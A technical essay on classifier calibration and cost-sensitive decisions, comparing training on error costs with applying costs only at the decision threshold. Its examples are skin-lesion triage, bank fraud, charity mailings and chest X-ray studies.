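The cost of grouping loss depends on where the threshold is. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) first works out the cost of miscalibration. Let W be the extra cost of a miss plus the extra cost of a false alarm (W is 20 for the skin spots). If a score and the frequency c lie on opposite sides of the threshold p*, miscalibration adds W · |c − p*| to the cost of each case with that score. Otherwise it adds nothing.

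There is no such exact formula for grouping loss, because true probabilities with the same variance can lie on different sides of the threshold. If g is the grouping loss at a score, the average waste per case after calibration is at most

(W/2) · (√(g + (c − p*)²) − |c − p*|).

It is at least W · (g − v) whenever g is larger than v, where v is (1 − c)(c − p*) if c is above the threshold and c(p* − c) if it is below. Here are the bounds for the 1,000 spots, for three different costs of a miss:

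| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Lower bound | Actual waste per spot | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The grouping loss does no harm at a threshold of 0.01, since both kinds of spot should go to a specialist. When the threshold equals the score, half of the decisions are wrong whichever way the doctor decides. Grouping loss therefore matters most for scores near the threshold, where miscalibration does little harm.

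The same paper tests these quantities with six pretrained language models, 14 hate speech datasets and 11 thresholds. The estimated cost of miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions, while the ECE was a very poor predictor. The estimated cost of grouping loss explained about half of the variation in how much further training improved decisions beyond what isotonic regression had achieved. The ECE, the Brier score and the AUC each explained at most a tenth. More elaborate recalibration methods were no better than isotonic regression. Retraining the last layer helped more, as one would expect if much of the remaining cost came from grouping loss.

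### When the costs depend on the features

All the spots in the example have the same costs. Calibration gives a weaker guarantee when costs differ from case to case, because the cost may be related to the probability.

Each of the bank transfers from earlier costs €10 to stop and has a threshold of €10 divided by its amount. Suppose a network gives 1,000 transfers a fraud score of 0.008, and eight of them are fraudulent.

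| Amount | Transfers | Frauds | True probability | Score | Threshold | Bank's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 800 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.008 | 0.10 | let through | let through |
| €1,000 | 200 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.01 | let through | stop |

The bank uses a perfectly calibrated score and applies the correct threshold to every transfer, but it still makes the wrong decision on every large one. It loses €6,000 on the large transfers, when stopping all 200 of them would have cost €2,000. It also underestimates its losses. Letting every transfer through would cost €2,240 if the scores were right for both amounts, but it actually costs €6,200.

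The remedy follows from the decision rule. Among transfers with score s and amount a, stopping costs €10 each, and letting them through costs a times the frequency of fraud in that group. The bank should therefore compare P(fraud | s, a) with the threshold. Comparing s instead is safe at every amount if

P(fraud | s, a) = s.

Overall calibration guarantees calibration within cost groups only if fraud is unrelated to the amount among transfers with the same score. A bank can hardly assume that, because fraudsters choose how much to take. A charity has a similar problem if people who give large sums respond less often than their scores imply.

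A separate reliability diagram for each band of amounts would show the problem. If 0.008 were the right probability for the large transfers, a sample of 200 would contain 1.6 frauds on average, and six or more less than 1% of the time. A correction fitted to all transfers together would not fix the problem, because the overall frequency is already right.

Methods with "cost" in their name don't necessarily address this. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* proposes penalising underestimates of a probability more than overestimates, such as five times as much in cancer detection. But it applies the same penalties to every case, so it doesn't distinguish large transfers from small ones. One of its methods trains many classifiers on resampled data and aims for a high percentile of their predictions instead of the middle. This deliberately raises the outputs, so a doctor who also applied a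 low threshold because misses are costly would count that cost twice.

### Calibration within many groups

A bank that groups amounts into a few bands can fit a separate correction for each band. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) automates this by using a tree to find regions of the feature space that need different corrections. Perez-Lebel and colleagues reuse the regions from their estimate of grouping loss, and replace each output with the frequency of the class among cases with the same score in the same region. With enough data, this method can't make decisions worse on average than ordinary recalibration does. In the hate-speech tests, it improved decisions less than retraining the last layer did, but took much less computing.

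A model can be equally confident about two groups but less accurate for one of them. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports an XGBoost model's confidence and accuracy for groups defined by ethnicity and education. Two of the groups had almost the same average confidence, 0.560 and 0.561, but the model's accuracy was 48% for one and 54% for the other. Across all groups, confidence exceeded accuracy by 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points.

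Separate corrections stop working when groups overlap. A large transfer to a foreign account belongs to both "large" and "foreign", and the two corrections may give it different probabilities. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires one set of outputs to be calibrated within every group on a long list, including overlapping ones. The list might contain every group that a small decision tree can pick out. If it includes the large transfers, their output has to rise to 0.03, and the bank will stop them. Multicalibration doesn't guarantee calibration within groups that aren't on the list.

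According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), multicalibrated outputs can be converted into near-optimal decisions for a broad family of costs. The same paper cites a method by Noarov and Roth that needs roughly 1/ε³ + (log N)/ε² labelled cases for N groups and an error of ε, leaving out constants and smaller factors. With a thousand groups, that is about 1,700 cases for an error of 0.1 and over a million for an error of 0.01. Going from a thousand groups to a million adds only about 6% to the larger figure. Reducing the error therefore takes far more additional data than adding groups does. This is a problem for a clinic whose threshold is 0.01, because an error of that size could double a probability of 0.01 or reduce it to zero.

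Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, try to improve individual outputs without naming any groups, by penalising a network during training for giving different outputs to cases with similar learned features. This lowered the log loss on all eleven of their main benchmarks. But by their own analysis, if two neighbouring cases have true probabilities of 0.02 and 0.18 and get the same output, the two errors add up to at least 0.16, whatever that output is.

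### Decision calibration

With many classes, even ordinary calibration becomes hard to achieve. A network that distinguishes seven skin diseases outputs seven probabilities for each case. It is fully calibrated if, among all cases with the same seven probabilities, each disease occurs with a frequency equal to its probability. The amount of data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

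*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim et al., 2021) proposes a weaker requirement called decision calibration, which is defined for a set of possible cost matrices. Suppose a hospital chooses its actions using one matrix from the set and measures the resulting costs using the same matrix or another from the set. The outputs are decision-calibrated if, for every such pair of matrices, the average cost the hospital would expect if the outputs were true probabilities equals the average cost it actually incurs.

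This guarantees that the hospital knows its average cost in advance and can't lower it by acting on the outputs as if its errors had other costs from the set. If the hospital chooses among a limited number of actions, the amount of data required grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes.

Their correction looks for a way to divide the outputs into regions, one per action, so that the average outputs differ as much as possible from the actual class frequencies. It shifts the outputs in each region by the difference and repeats until no large difference remains. They tested it on HAM10000 with 500 random cost tables and three actions. About five rounds brought the expected costs much closer to the actual ones, and closer than an established multi-class correction did, but the decisions improved only slightly.

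Decision calibration doesn't solve either of the problems above. The predictions for the 1,000 skin spots satisfy it, because the doctor expects referrals to have an average cost of 0.90 and they do. No other rule based on the score alone does better, and the waste comes from information that the score has lost. The guarantee doesn't cover the transfers, because Zhao and colleagues assume that costs don't depend on the features. They say that decision rules that use the features directly need tools such as multicalibration.

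Other decision-based definitions have the same limitation. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure of the largest payoff anyone could lose by trusting the outputs, across all decision tasks with bounded payoffs. These payoffs also depend only on the action and the outcome, so the measure is zero for both the skin spots and the transfers.

*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends decision calibration to costs that aren't simple averages over outcomes, such as those of risk-averse decision-makers. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) notes that measuring decision calibration exactly takes time exponential in the number of classes, even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues used an approximation that works with gradient descent and still found some benefit with 1,000 classes.

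### Is there a right probability for one case?

Another feature could change a spot's probability again from 0.02, so it may seem odd to call 0.10 the wrong probability. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* examines QRISK3, the successor to the British heart-risk formula discussed earlier. Many patients' predicted risks changed substantially once the model accounted for differences between their general practices. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* explains that British guidelines recommend considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at a risk of 10%, so such a change can alter a patient's treatment.

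Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's decomposition makes the objection precise. Noise is "irreducible" only for the given features, and a new feature can turn part of it into an error that a better model would avoid. Suppose that comparing a spot with the patient's other moles would split the 18% group into equal halves with probabilities of 6% and 30%. The new feature would then explain 0.0144 of the group's irreducible noise of 0.1476, leaving 0.1332.

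This is a good reason not to speak of a patient's one true risk, but to make a decision the doctor needs only the best estimate from the available features. Comparing P(y|x) with the threshold gives the lowest average cost of any rule that uses only x, whatever other features exist. Two doctors who have different features for the same patient can therefore both be deciding as well as their information allows.

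We can calculate the value of a further feature in the same way. A test that separated the 2% spots from the 18% spots would save 0.30 of the cost of a needless referral per patient, so it would be worth using if it cost less than that. Comparing the 18% spots with the patient's other moles would describe the risk better but save nothing, because the resulting probabilities, 6% and 30%, are both above the 5% threshold and the doctor should refer the patient either way.

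The objection also doesn't justify leaving the amount of a transfer out of the fraud estimate. The bank already uses the amount to set the threshold, so a fraud probability that ignores it isn't the best available estimate.

The reply works for someone who makes many decisions and cares about their average cost. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee is one that a model's supplier can give to a hospital but that the hospital can't pass on to each patient. The average may still be wrong for a particular patient with a harmless spot.

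## Should costs enter the training, or only the decision?

A bank that wants to avoid costly mistakes can train a network in the ordinary way, read its outputs as probabilities of fraud and compare each one with the threshold for that payment. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, call this "predict-then-optimize". The alternative, "predict-and-optimize", includes the costs in training so that expensive cases have more influence on what the network learns. For networks large enough to learn the probabilities, the evidence mostly favours using the costs only in the decision. The argument for training on costs is that accuracy matters only where it changes a decision.

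### What a class weight does to the output

The simplest way to build in costs is to multiply the loss on one class by a number w. If a missed melanoma is 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy, a developer might set w to 99 for melanomas. Suppose a share p of the spots with certain features are melanomas, and the network gives them a melanoma output of q. The expected loss is

−w·p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q),

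which is lowest at

q = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p).

The weight multiplies the odds of melanoma by w, so the best output is no longer P(y|x).

| True probability | Best output with w = 99 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |

The biopsy threshold of 0.01 now corresponds to an output of 0.5, so a doctor who chooses the class with the larger output makes the right decision. A doctor who applies the 0.01 threshold to the weighted output counts the cost twice and biopsies every spot whose chance of melanoma is above about one in ten thousand.

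Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, checked the formula on a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it on a collection of 112,120 images, giving pneumonia a share β of the total weight, with β at 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. The outputs were calibrated only at 0.5. At the other two settings they were too high by about the amount the formula predicts, and the reverse formula,

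p = (1 − β)q / (β + (1 − 2β)q),

restored the calibration. Caplin and colleagues averaged several networks for each setting, which usually reduces overconfidence, so the formula may work less well for a single network.

Dividing the odds by 99 to correct for the weight should also work less well for a network that has overfitted. A weight of 99 has about the same effect on the loss of a correctly classified case as lowering its margin by log 99, or 4.6. If training continues until the margins are much larger than that, the weight has little influence, and dividing the odds by 99 will make the probabilities too low.

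Some ways of building costs into training lose information that no formula can recover. Suppose two lung diseases have the same treatment, so confusing them does no harm. Training on those costs doesn't penalize the network for confusing the diseases, so it may not learn to tell them apart. If a new drug later works for only one of them, the hospital has to retrain the network, whereas a network trained on the plain labels would already give a separate probability for each disease.

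### Elkan's rebalancing theorem

Many developers change the training data instead of the loss, by duplicating rare cases or discarding common ones. Elkan gave the general formula for doing this correctly, which he said nobody had published before. Suppose the right threshold is p*, but the learning method produces a classifier that acts at a threshold of p₀. The developer should then multiply the number of negative cases by

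[p* / (1 − p*)] · [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

Most methods use a threshold of p₀ = 0.5, so for p* = 0.01 the factor is 1/99. With 100 melanomas and 9,900 harmless spots, the developer would keep 100 of the harmless spots. The theorem follows from the base-rate correction described earlier and requires that discarding doesn't change the mix of harmless spots. Using 99 copies of each melanoma gives the same ratio without losing data. But Petrides and Verbeke (2020), in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*, warn that duplication lengthens training and may lead to overfitting.

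Elkan proves the theorem but advises against relying on it. A Bayesian classifier such as naive Bayes builds a separate model of each class, so changing the number of cases in a class changes only its estimated base rate. The splits in a decision tree also depend very little on the balance of the classes, and with one standard splitting criterion they don't depend on it at all. Pruning does depend on it, so he recommends leaving the tree unpruned. For both methods, he advises training on the data as they are, smoothing the estimated probabilities and then choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost for each case.

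Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling the data, moving the decision threshold and adjusting the cost matrix all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve. Moving the threshold could therefore achieve any trade-off between misses and false alarms that resampling could.

Elkan's argument doesn't automatically extend to deep networks. A network learns its features by reducing the loss, so weighting the loss by cost can change those features as well as the decision boundary.

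### A test on deep networks

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether that change helps. They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with "no finding", and trained two versions of a 121-layer network for 40 epochs. In one version, pneumonia had 99 times the weight of any other class. They trained the other with ordinary cross-entropy, then multiplied its pneumonia output by 99 and rescaled all the outputs to sum to one. They trained each version five times and compared the two on the weighted loss, which the weighted network had been trained to reduce.

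The ordinary network with adjusted outputs had the lower weighted loss at every epoch of every run. Autor and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three other lung and heart conditions, and with Vision Transformers on two sets of small photographs. The table gives the lowest loss on the test images, averaged over the five runs.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted training | Ordinary training, adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
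|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

In every row but infiltration, the worst run with ordinary training beat the best run with weighted training. Weighting all the chest conditions by their rarity, a common remedy for unbalanced data, gave the same result.

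The adjustment is essential, because without it the ordinary network did clearly worse on the weighted loss than the weighted network. So a developer who drops the class weights and then picks the most likely class will do worse than before.

The decisions improved less than the loss did. Autor and colleagues also measured how often each network picked the right class, counting pneumonia 99 times as much as the other classes. This score was 0.309 for ordinary training and 0.292 for weighted training. There was no difference for cardiomegaly and infiltration. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so the test set of about 18,000 images probably contained only about 55 cases. Training the network five times averages out chance variation in training but doesn't add pneumonia cases to the test set. The size of the gain for pneumonia is so uncertain for that reason, but the agreement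 across six classes and two kinds of network makes its direction convincing.

This result may not fully apply to decisions between two classes, such as fraud and no fraud. Autor and colleagues report that an earlier study with only "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" found a statistically significant but economically small effect. They suspect that weighting does more harm when there are more classes.

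### Why would weighting make a network learn less?

Autor and colleagues separate what a network learns about a case from the output it then gives. Weighting the training loss produces the right outputs for the decision, but it can also reduce how much the network gains from learning to tell cases apart. With a weight of 99, the best output is 0.96 for a true probability of 0.2 and 0.997 for a true probability of 0.8. A network that can't tell such cases apart can output about 0.99 for all of them with very little increase in loss.

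As an invented example, suppose a network gives the same output to a group of spots, but could learn to split the group into two equal halves with different probabilities. The table shows how much the split would reduce the group's average loss. The weights are 1.98 for melanomas and 0.02 for harmless spots, which keeps their ratio at 99 and their average at one, so that the two losses are comparable.

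| Probability in the whole group | Probabilities in the halves | Fall in ordinary loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 and 0.018 | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

Weighting reduces the reward for splitting the first group to less than a twentieth of its unweighted size. Increasing all the weights wouldn't help, because developers would have to take smaller training steps to compensate.

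But the second row is a problem for this explanation. A doctor with a threshold of 0.01 should biopsy both halves of the first group, so telling them apart doesn't help. Splitting the second group would spare half of its patients a biopsy, and the weighted loss rewards that split slightly more than the ordinary loss does. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting increases the reward at extreme probabilities. The smaller reward in the first row can do harm only if the network learns something from ambiguous cases that helps it with the others, such as what a shadow on the lung looks like. This is plausible, since a deep network uses the same features for every case, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

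Weighting could also do harm by adding noise. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 melanomas, giving each melanoma a weight of 99 gives those 100 images half the total influence. By a standard formula for weighted averages, the whole set is then only as informative as about 400 equally weighted images. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation and object that, if it were right, ordinary training would win even without the adjustment. The objection doesn't seem decisive, because unadjusted outputs, however precise, estimate a different quantity from the one that the weighted loss rewards. Both explanations lead to the same advice for a large network.

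### When the model can't learn everything

Weighting can help a model that is too simple to estimate P(y|x) everywhere. Suppose a small model can add only one of the two splits in the table. The group with a probability of 0.5 contains 100 spots, and the group with a probability of 0.01 contains 1,000.

Splitting the first group would lower the total ordinary loss by 19.3, and splitting the second by 3.7. Ordinary training therefore splits the first group, which changes no decision. With weights, the reductions are 0.8 and 4.1, so the model splits the second group. The doctor can then leave 500 spots alone and biopsy the other 500, which saves the equivalent of 400 needless biopsies compared with treating all 1,000 alike. A larger model could make both splits, so ordinary training would be enough.

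Vanderschueren and colleagues illustrate the same point with a classifier that can only draw a straight line between two classes. If costs differ only by class, the best line moves away from the class whose errors cost more but keeps its angle. If costs differ from case to case, the best line may also have a different angle, because getting high-cost cases right can outweigh extra errors on low-cost ones. Changing the threshold after training cannot change the line's angle.

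Real networks are also limited by their data, even if they are large enough. This may be why Golgoon and colleagues got their best result on simulated card payments after further training on the costs.

### Losses for costs that vary from case to case

Developers have two main ways to put individual costs into the loss. One is to weight each case's cross-entropy by the cost of getting that case wrong. In the earlier bank example, stopping a transfer costs €10 and missing a fraud costs the transfer amount, A. Compared with the right decision, a missed fraud therefore costs A − 10 and a false alarm costs 10, and these are the weights. For the €1,000 transfers, which had a 3% probability of fraud, the output that minimizes the expected weighted loss is 0.75. For the €100 transfers, which had a probability of 0.25%, it is 0.02. The bank can use a single cut-off of 0.5 for every transfer because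 the outputs already account for the amounts.

The other way is to use the expected cost itself as the loss. If f is the network's output for "stop" and p the true probability of fraud, the expected loss for a transfer is

10·f + (1 − f)·p·A.

This is a straight line in f, so the best output is 1 if p·A is above €10 and 0 if it is below. The output is then a decision, not a usable probability. Training can also be difficult, because the slope of the loss is small when the network is confidently wrong. If the network gives a fraudulent €1,000 transfer an output of 0.001, the slope with respect to the logit is about 1, compared with about 990 for the weighted cross-entropy.

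Scott (2011), in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*, showed when such substitute losses lead to the decisions with the lowest cost. Let Z be the amount a person gives in reply to a letter, which may be zero, and let γ be the cost of the letter. The charity should write if Z will exceed γ, and a wrong decision costs the difference between Z and γ. Scott shows that the best policy is to write whenever the average of Z for people with features x is above γ. This is the same as the earlier rule for donors, because that average equals the chance of a gift times the average size of a gift when one is made.

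A loss that counts the cost of wrong decisions jumps where the decision changes, so gradient descent can't use it. A smoother loss, with each case weighted by |Z − γ|, is used instead. With the weighted version of cross-entropy, the best output for a person with a 5% chance of giving $20 is 0.60 when a letter costs $0.68. The output is above one half because the letter is worth sending, even though the person will probably give nothing.

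Scott proved that decisions approach the lowest possible cost as the substitute loss approaches its minimum. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, excess cost is never larger than excess loss. For cross-entropy, the guarantee is weaker and depends on how widely gifts vary. If gifts have an upper limit, cutting a small excess loss by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound on excess cost by a factor of about 32. If only their variance is limited, the factor is 10.

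These results justify training on individual costs, but they don't show that it works better than estimating probabilities and applying the costs afterwards. The minimum in the theorem is the lowest loss that any function could reach, and a model flexible enough to reach it could also learn P(y|x).

### What comparisons on real data found

*Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Correa Bahnsen, 2015) compares the strategies on five data sets covering card fraud, credit scoring, marketing and churn (customers leaving a company), using costs from each business. In the marketing data, a Portuguese bank loses about €49 if it fails to phone a client with a €10,000 balance who would have opened a deposit account, but only about €2.50 if the client's balance is €500.

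He measured savings, meaning the percentage by which a method reduces costs compared with the cheaper of two policies, acting on every case or on none. These are the results for random forests, which average many decision trees:

| Method | Fraud | Churn | Credit 1 | Credit 2 | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, most likely class | 33% | 0% | 15% | 3% | −26% |
| Training on cases sampled by cost | 38% | 11% | 50% | 31% | 38% |
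| Ordinary training, cheapest decision | 62% | 4% | 49% | 30% | 37% |
| The same, with calibrated probabilities | 64% | 9% | 49% | 31% | 48% |

Ignoring the costs worked poorly on every data set. The method in the second row kept each training case with a probability proportional to its cost, which shrank the marketing set from 15,346 cases to 1,644. On credit, this method still did about as well as cost-based decisions, and it perhaps did better on churn, where the data included only 455 customers who left. On fraud and marketing, cost-based decisions with calibrated probabilities did much better.

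Calibration didn't always help. For logistic regression on the fraud data, it reduced the savings from 46% to 9%. A bank should therefore check how a correction affects its costs before relying on it.

Later experiments in the thesis are more favourable to training on costs. Correa Bahnsen's ensembles of decision trees, whose splits are chosen by how much money they save, ranked first overall. One of them was close to the best method on all five data sets. Logistic regression with cost-based decisions was the best on two of the sets but did very poorly on the other three. It is a simple model, so its probabilities may have been too inaccurate to produce good decisions.

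Vanderschueren and colleagues made a broader comparison, using nine data sets from similar businesses. They found that how decisions were made generally affected costs more than the loss used in training did. Applying costs only at the decision was also generally better than applying them in training as well, which can easily count a cost twice.

In *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning*, the same group, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, compared training on each case's own costs with training on the average costs for its class. They trained six types of model both ways on nine data sets, the largest with 590,540 cases. Individual costs gave higher average savings for five of the six types and made no difference for the other. For a neural network with weighted cross-entropy, using individual costs raised savings from 35% to 40% but lowered AUC from 0.78 to 0.76. A bank that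 chose between the two networks by AUC would have picked the one that saved less. The study left cost-based thresholds to future work, so it doesn't show whether either kind of training works better than applying the right threshold to a good probability estimate.

### When nobody knows the costs in advance

A bank knows the amount of a transfer before it decides, but a charity has to estimate what each person would give. Zadrozny and Elkan study this problem in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*. The charity has gift amounts only for people who gave, and they aren't typical of everyone on the mailing list, a problem economists call sample selection bias. The size of a gift is also related to the probability that the person gives.

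Suppose half of the people on a list respond to 10% of letters and give $5, while the other half respond to 2% and give $50. The charity's probability model distinguishes the two halves, but its gift model can't. Five out of six gifts come from the first half, so the average gift is $12.50, and the gift model predicts that amount for everyone.

| | Chance of a gift | Predicted income per letter | True income per letter | Charity's decision | Right decision |
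|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small donors | 10% | $1.25 | $0.50 | write | don't write |
| Rare large donors | 2% | $0.25 | $1.00 | don't write | write |

When each letter costs $0.68, the charity gets every decision wrong, even though its probabilities are perfect and its estimate of the average gift is correct for donors as a whole.

Zadrozny and Elkan base their correction on a two-step method developed by the economist James Heckman. The analyst first models who gives, then adds a term computed from that model to the regression that predicts gift size. In the example, the regression could then learn that people who rarely respond give more, and predict $5 for one half of the list and $50 for the other. The correction relies on the estimated probabilities, so an error in them now affects both factors in the expected income.

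Zadrozny and Elkan report that their methods did well against MetaCost on data from the 1998 donation contest. MetaCost puts the costs into training by relabelling each training case with its lowest-cost decision and training a new classifier on those labels.

Scott's approach avoids the selection problem differently. The charity knows Z for everyone who received a letter, because Z is zero for those who didn't give. A model trained directly on Z − γ can therefore use data from all of them, and the decision requires no separate estimate of the gift. But about 95% of the people in the contest gave nothing, so a few large gifts would strongly influence such a model.

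### Choosing a strategy

Costs change more often than the relation between features and classes. Petrides and Verbeke point out that anyone who puts costs into the training data has to retrain the model when those costs change. A network that estimates probabilities needs only a new threshold, so two hospitals that disagree about the harm of a missed cancer can use the same network with different thresholds. This is a strong reason to start with ordinary training, even where both strategies would perform equally well on today's costs.

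Training on costs is most attractive when the model has to stay simple, or when its user can't estimate the costs of a new case. It may also help when decisions depend on each other, as when a bank has enough investigators for only 100 transfers a day, or a delivery firm plans a route using predicted travel times. According to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026), training on the final cost is effective for such problems but often requires solving the planning problem repeatedly. *Benchmarking PtO and PnO Methods in the Predictive Combinatorial Optimization Regime* notes that supporters of this approach claim it leads to better decisions, but that the field lacked a systematic comparison with the two-step approach.

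A bank can find out which strategy works better for its own payments by adding up the costs of each on held-out data. For a fair test, it should calibrate the ordinary network and give each payment its own threshold, because a cost-trained model will easily beat a network used without regard to costs.

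## How do unequal error costs bear on medical imaging?

Hospitals have no figure for the cost of a missed melanoma or a needless operation, whereas a bank can take the cost of a missed fraud from the payment amount. The medical costs also depend partly on the patient. Doctors can still choose the action with the lowest expected cost, which is often not the action that fits the most probable diagnosis.

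### From a diagnosis to an action

A cost matrix for skin lesions works best with one row for each action the doctor can take, since several diagnoses lead to the same action. The costs below are invented. Each entry is the extra cost compared with the best action for that diagnosis, in units of one needless excision (cutting out a harmless spot). Basal cell carcinoma is a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. Actinic keratosis is a precancerous patch that doctors usually treat locally, for instance by freezing it.

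| Action | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Actinic keratosis | Mole | Benign keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | 50 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat locally | 45 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a network gives two lesions these outputs, and the outputs are the true probabilities:

| | Lesion 1 | Lesion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.05 | 0.02 |
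| Actinic keratosis | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Mole | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.20 | 0.525 |
| Expected cost of dismissing | 3.30 | 1.50 |
| Expected cost of treating locally | 2.85 | 0.62 |
| Expected cost of excising | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Lesion 1 is most probably a mole and has an 80% chance of being harmless, but excision has by far the lowest expected cost. Dismissal has an expected cost of 3.30, of which 2.50 comes from the 5% chance of melanoma. Lesion 2 is most probably a benign keratosis, but local treatment has the lowest expected cost. A doctor who acted on the most probable diagnosis would dismiss both patients.

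Few imaging studies seem to take this step. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 53 studies that used any of the medical image sets from its own experiments. About three quarters didn't report how they turned outputs into decisions. Godau and colleagues take this to mean that those studies picked the class with the largest output. Only one study mentioned recalibration.

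When researchers write down a cost matrix, the numbers can be arbitrary. In *CS-AF*, Zhuang, Chen and Chang (2020) ranked eight skin conditions by severity, from melanoma at 1 to benign keratosis at 8. They set the cost of each confusion to the square of the ratio between the two ranks and rescaled the results to run from 16 to 200. They offer the matrix only as an example for their experiments and invite others to supply better ones. Calling a melanoma a benign keratosis costs 200, but calling it a mole costs only about 62, even though either mistake leaves the same melanoma untreated. The implied threshold for melanoma is about 4% if the alternative is a benign keratosis and about 16% if it is a mole. Attaching costs to actions, as in the table above, avoids this particular flaw.

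Even with a sensible cost matrix, a hospital can't predict its costs from poor probabilities. Zhao and colleagues used a matrix based on medical knowledge for treating or not treating the seven conditions in HAM10000. The network they used was right about 90% of the time, but the actual cost was generally much higher than the cost predicted from its outputs. Their decision calibration method, described earlier, almost eliminated the difference.

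### Two patients with the same output

Costs also differ between patients with the same disease. Two hypothetical patients each have a spot that has a 5% probability of being melanoma and is harmless if it is not. One patient is 40 and healthy, while the other is 88, has heart disease and takes blood thinners.

| | Patient aged 40 | Patient aged 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of missing a melanoma | 50 | 15 |
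| Cost of a needless excision | 1 | 3 |
| Decision threshold | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Expected cost of leaving the spot | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| Expected cost of excising it | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Cheaper action | excise | leave |

The older patient's 15 is the benefit to him of removing a melanoma, minus the risk of the operation. It is lower than the younger patient's because a slow cancer may not have time to harm him, and a needless excision would be worse for him because he could bleed. Only the ratio of his two error costs affects the threshold, so the doctor has to judge how the two mistakes compare for him, not whether his melanoma matters less than the younger patient's.

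The cost of an error can depend as much on a patient's preferences as on their health. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer. Treatment is highly effective but can cause impotence and incontinence, while the untreated disease may take 10 to 15 years to become life-threatening. Men weigh these harms very differently, and Flores and colleagues stress that these are real differences in values, which better data wouldn't remove.

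*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* tests a formula that combines MRI findings with a blood marker to decide who needs a prostate biopsy. Raising the risk threshold for biopsy from 25% to 30% avoided 21 more biopsies, but six of them would have found significant cancer. The other 15 were needless, which is 2.5 needless biopsies avoided for each cancer missed. Only some men would accept this trade-off. The paper suggests a higher threshold for patients who especially want to avoid a biopsy, have serious other illnesses or have a short life expectancy.

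*Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?* concludes from such differences that the doctor should apply error costs to a predicted risk when making the decision, because those costs become known only when doctor and patient talk. If a classifier outputs only "malignant" or "benign", its output already reflects costs that someone else assumed.

But the same output may not mean the same probability for both patients. If the network receives only the image, and melanoma is more common in older than in younger patients with that output, the older patient's probability is above 5%. As with the bank transfers whose amount was related to fraud, a feature that determines the costs should also be used to estimate the probability.

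### What happens when dermatologists set the costs?

Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, trained a model using dermatologists' judgements of how good or bad each diagnostic outcome is. They started with a network trained on the HAM10000 image dataset to recognise seven skin conditions, which identified only 61.4% of the melanomas in 1,511 new images. Three dermatologists then agreed on a table of rewards and penalties for each combination of true and predicted diagnosis, with a heavy penalty for missing a melanoma. A second model learned from this table by reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose whatever earns the most reward. The second model identified 79.5% of the melanomas, and average accuracy across the conditions was slightly higher than the first model's, at 79.2% compared with 77.8%.

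In a test with 89 dermatologists, the new model also improved their decisions. They recognised 62.4% of melanomas from the images alone, 69.4% when they also saw the first network's outputs, and 83.9% when they saw the new model's outputs instead. Their treatment choices were optimal 57.4% of the time with the images alone, 61.7% with the first network's outputs, and 65.3% with the new model's.

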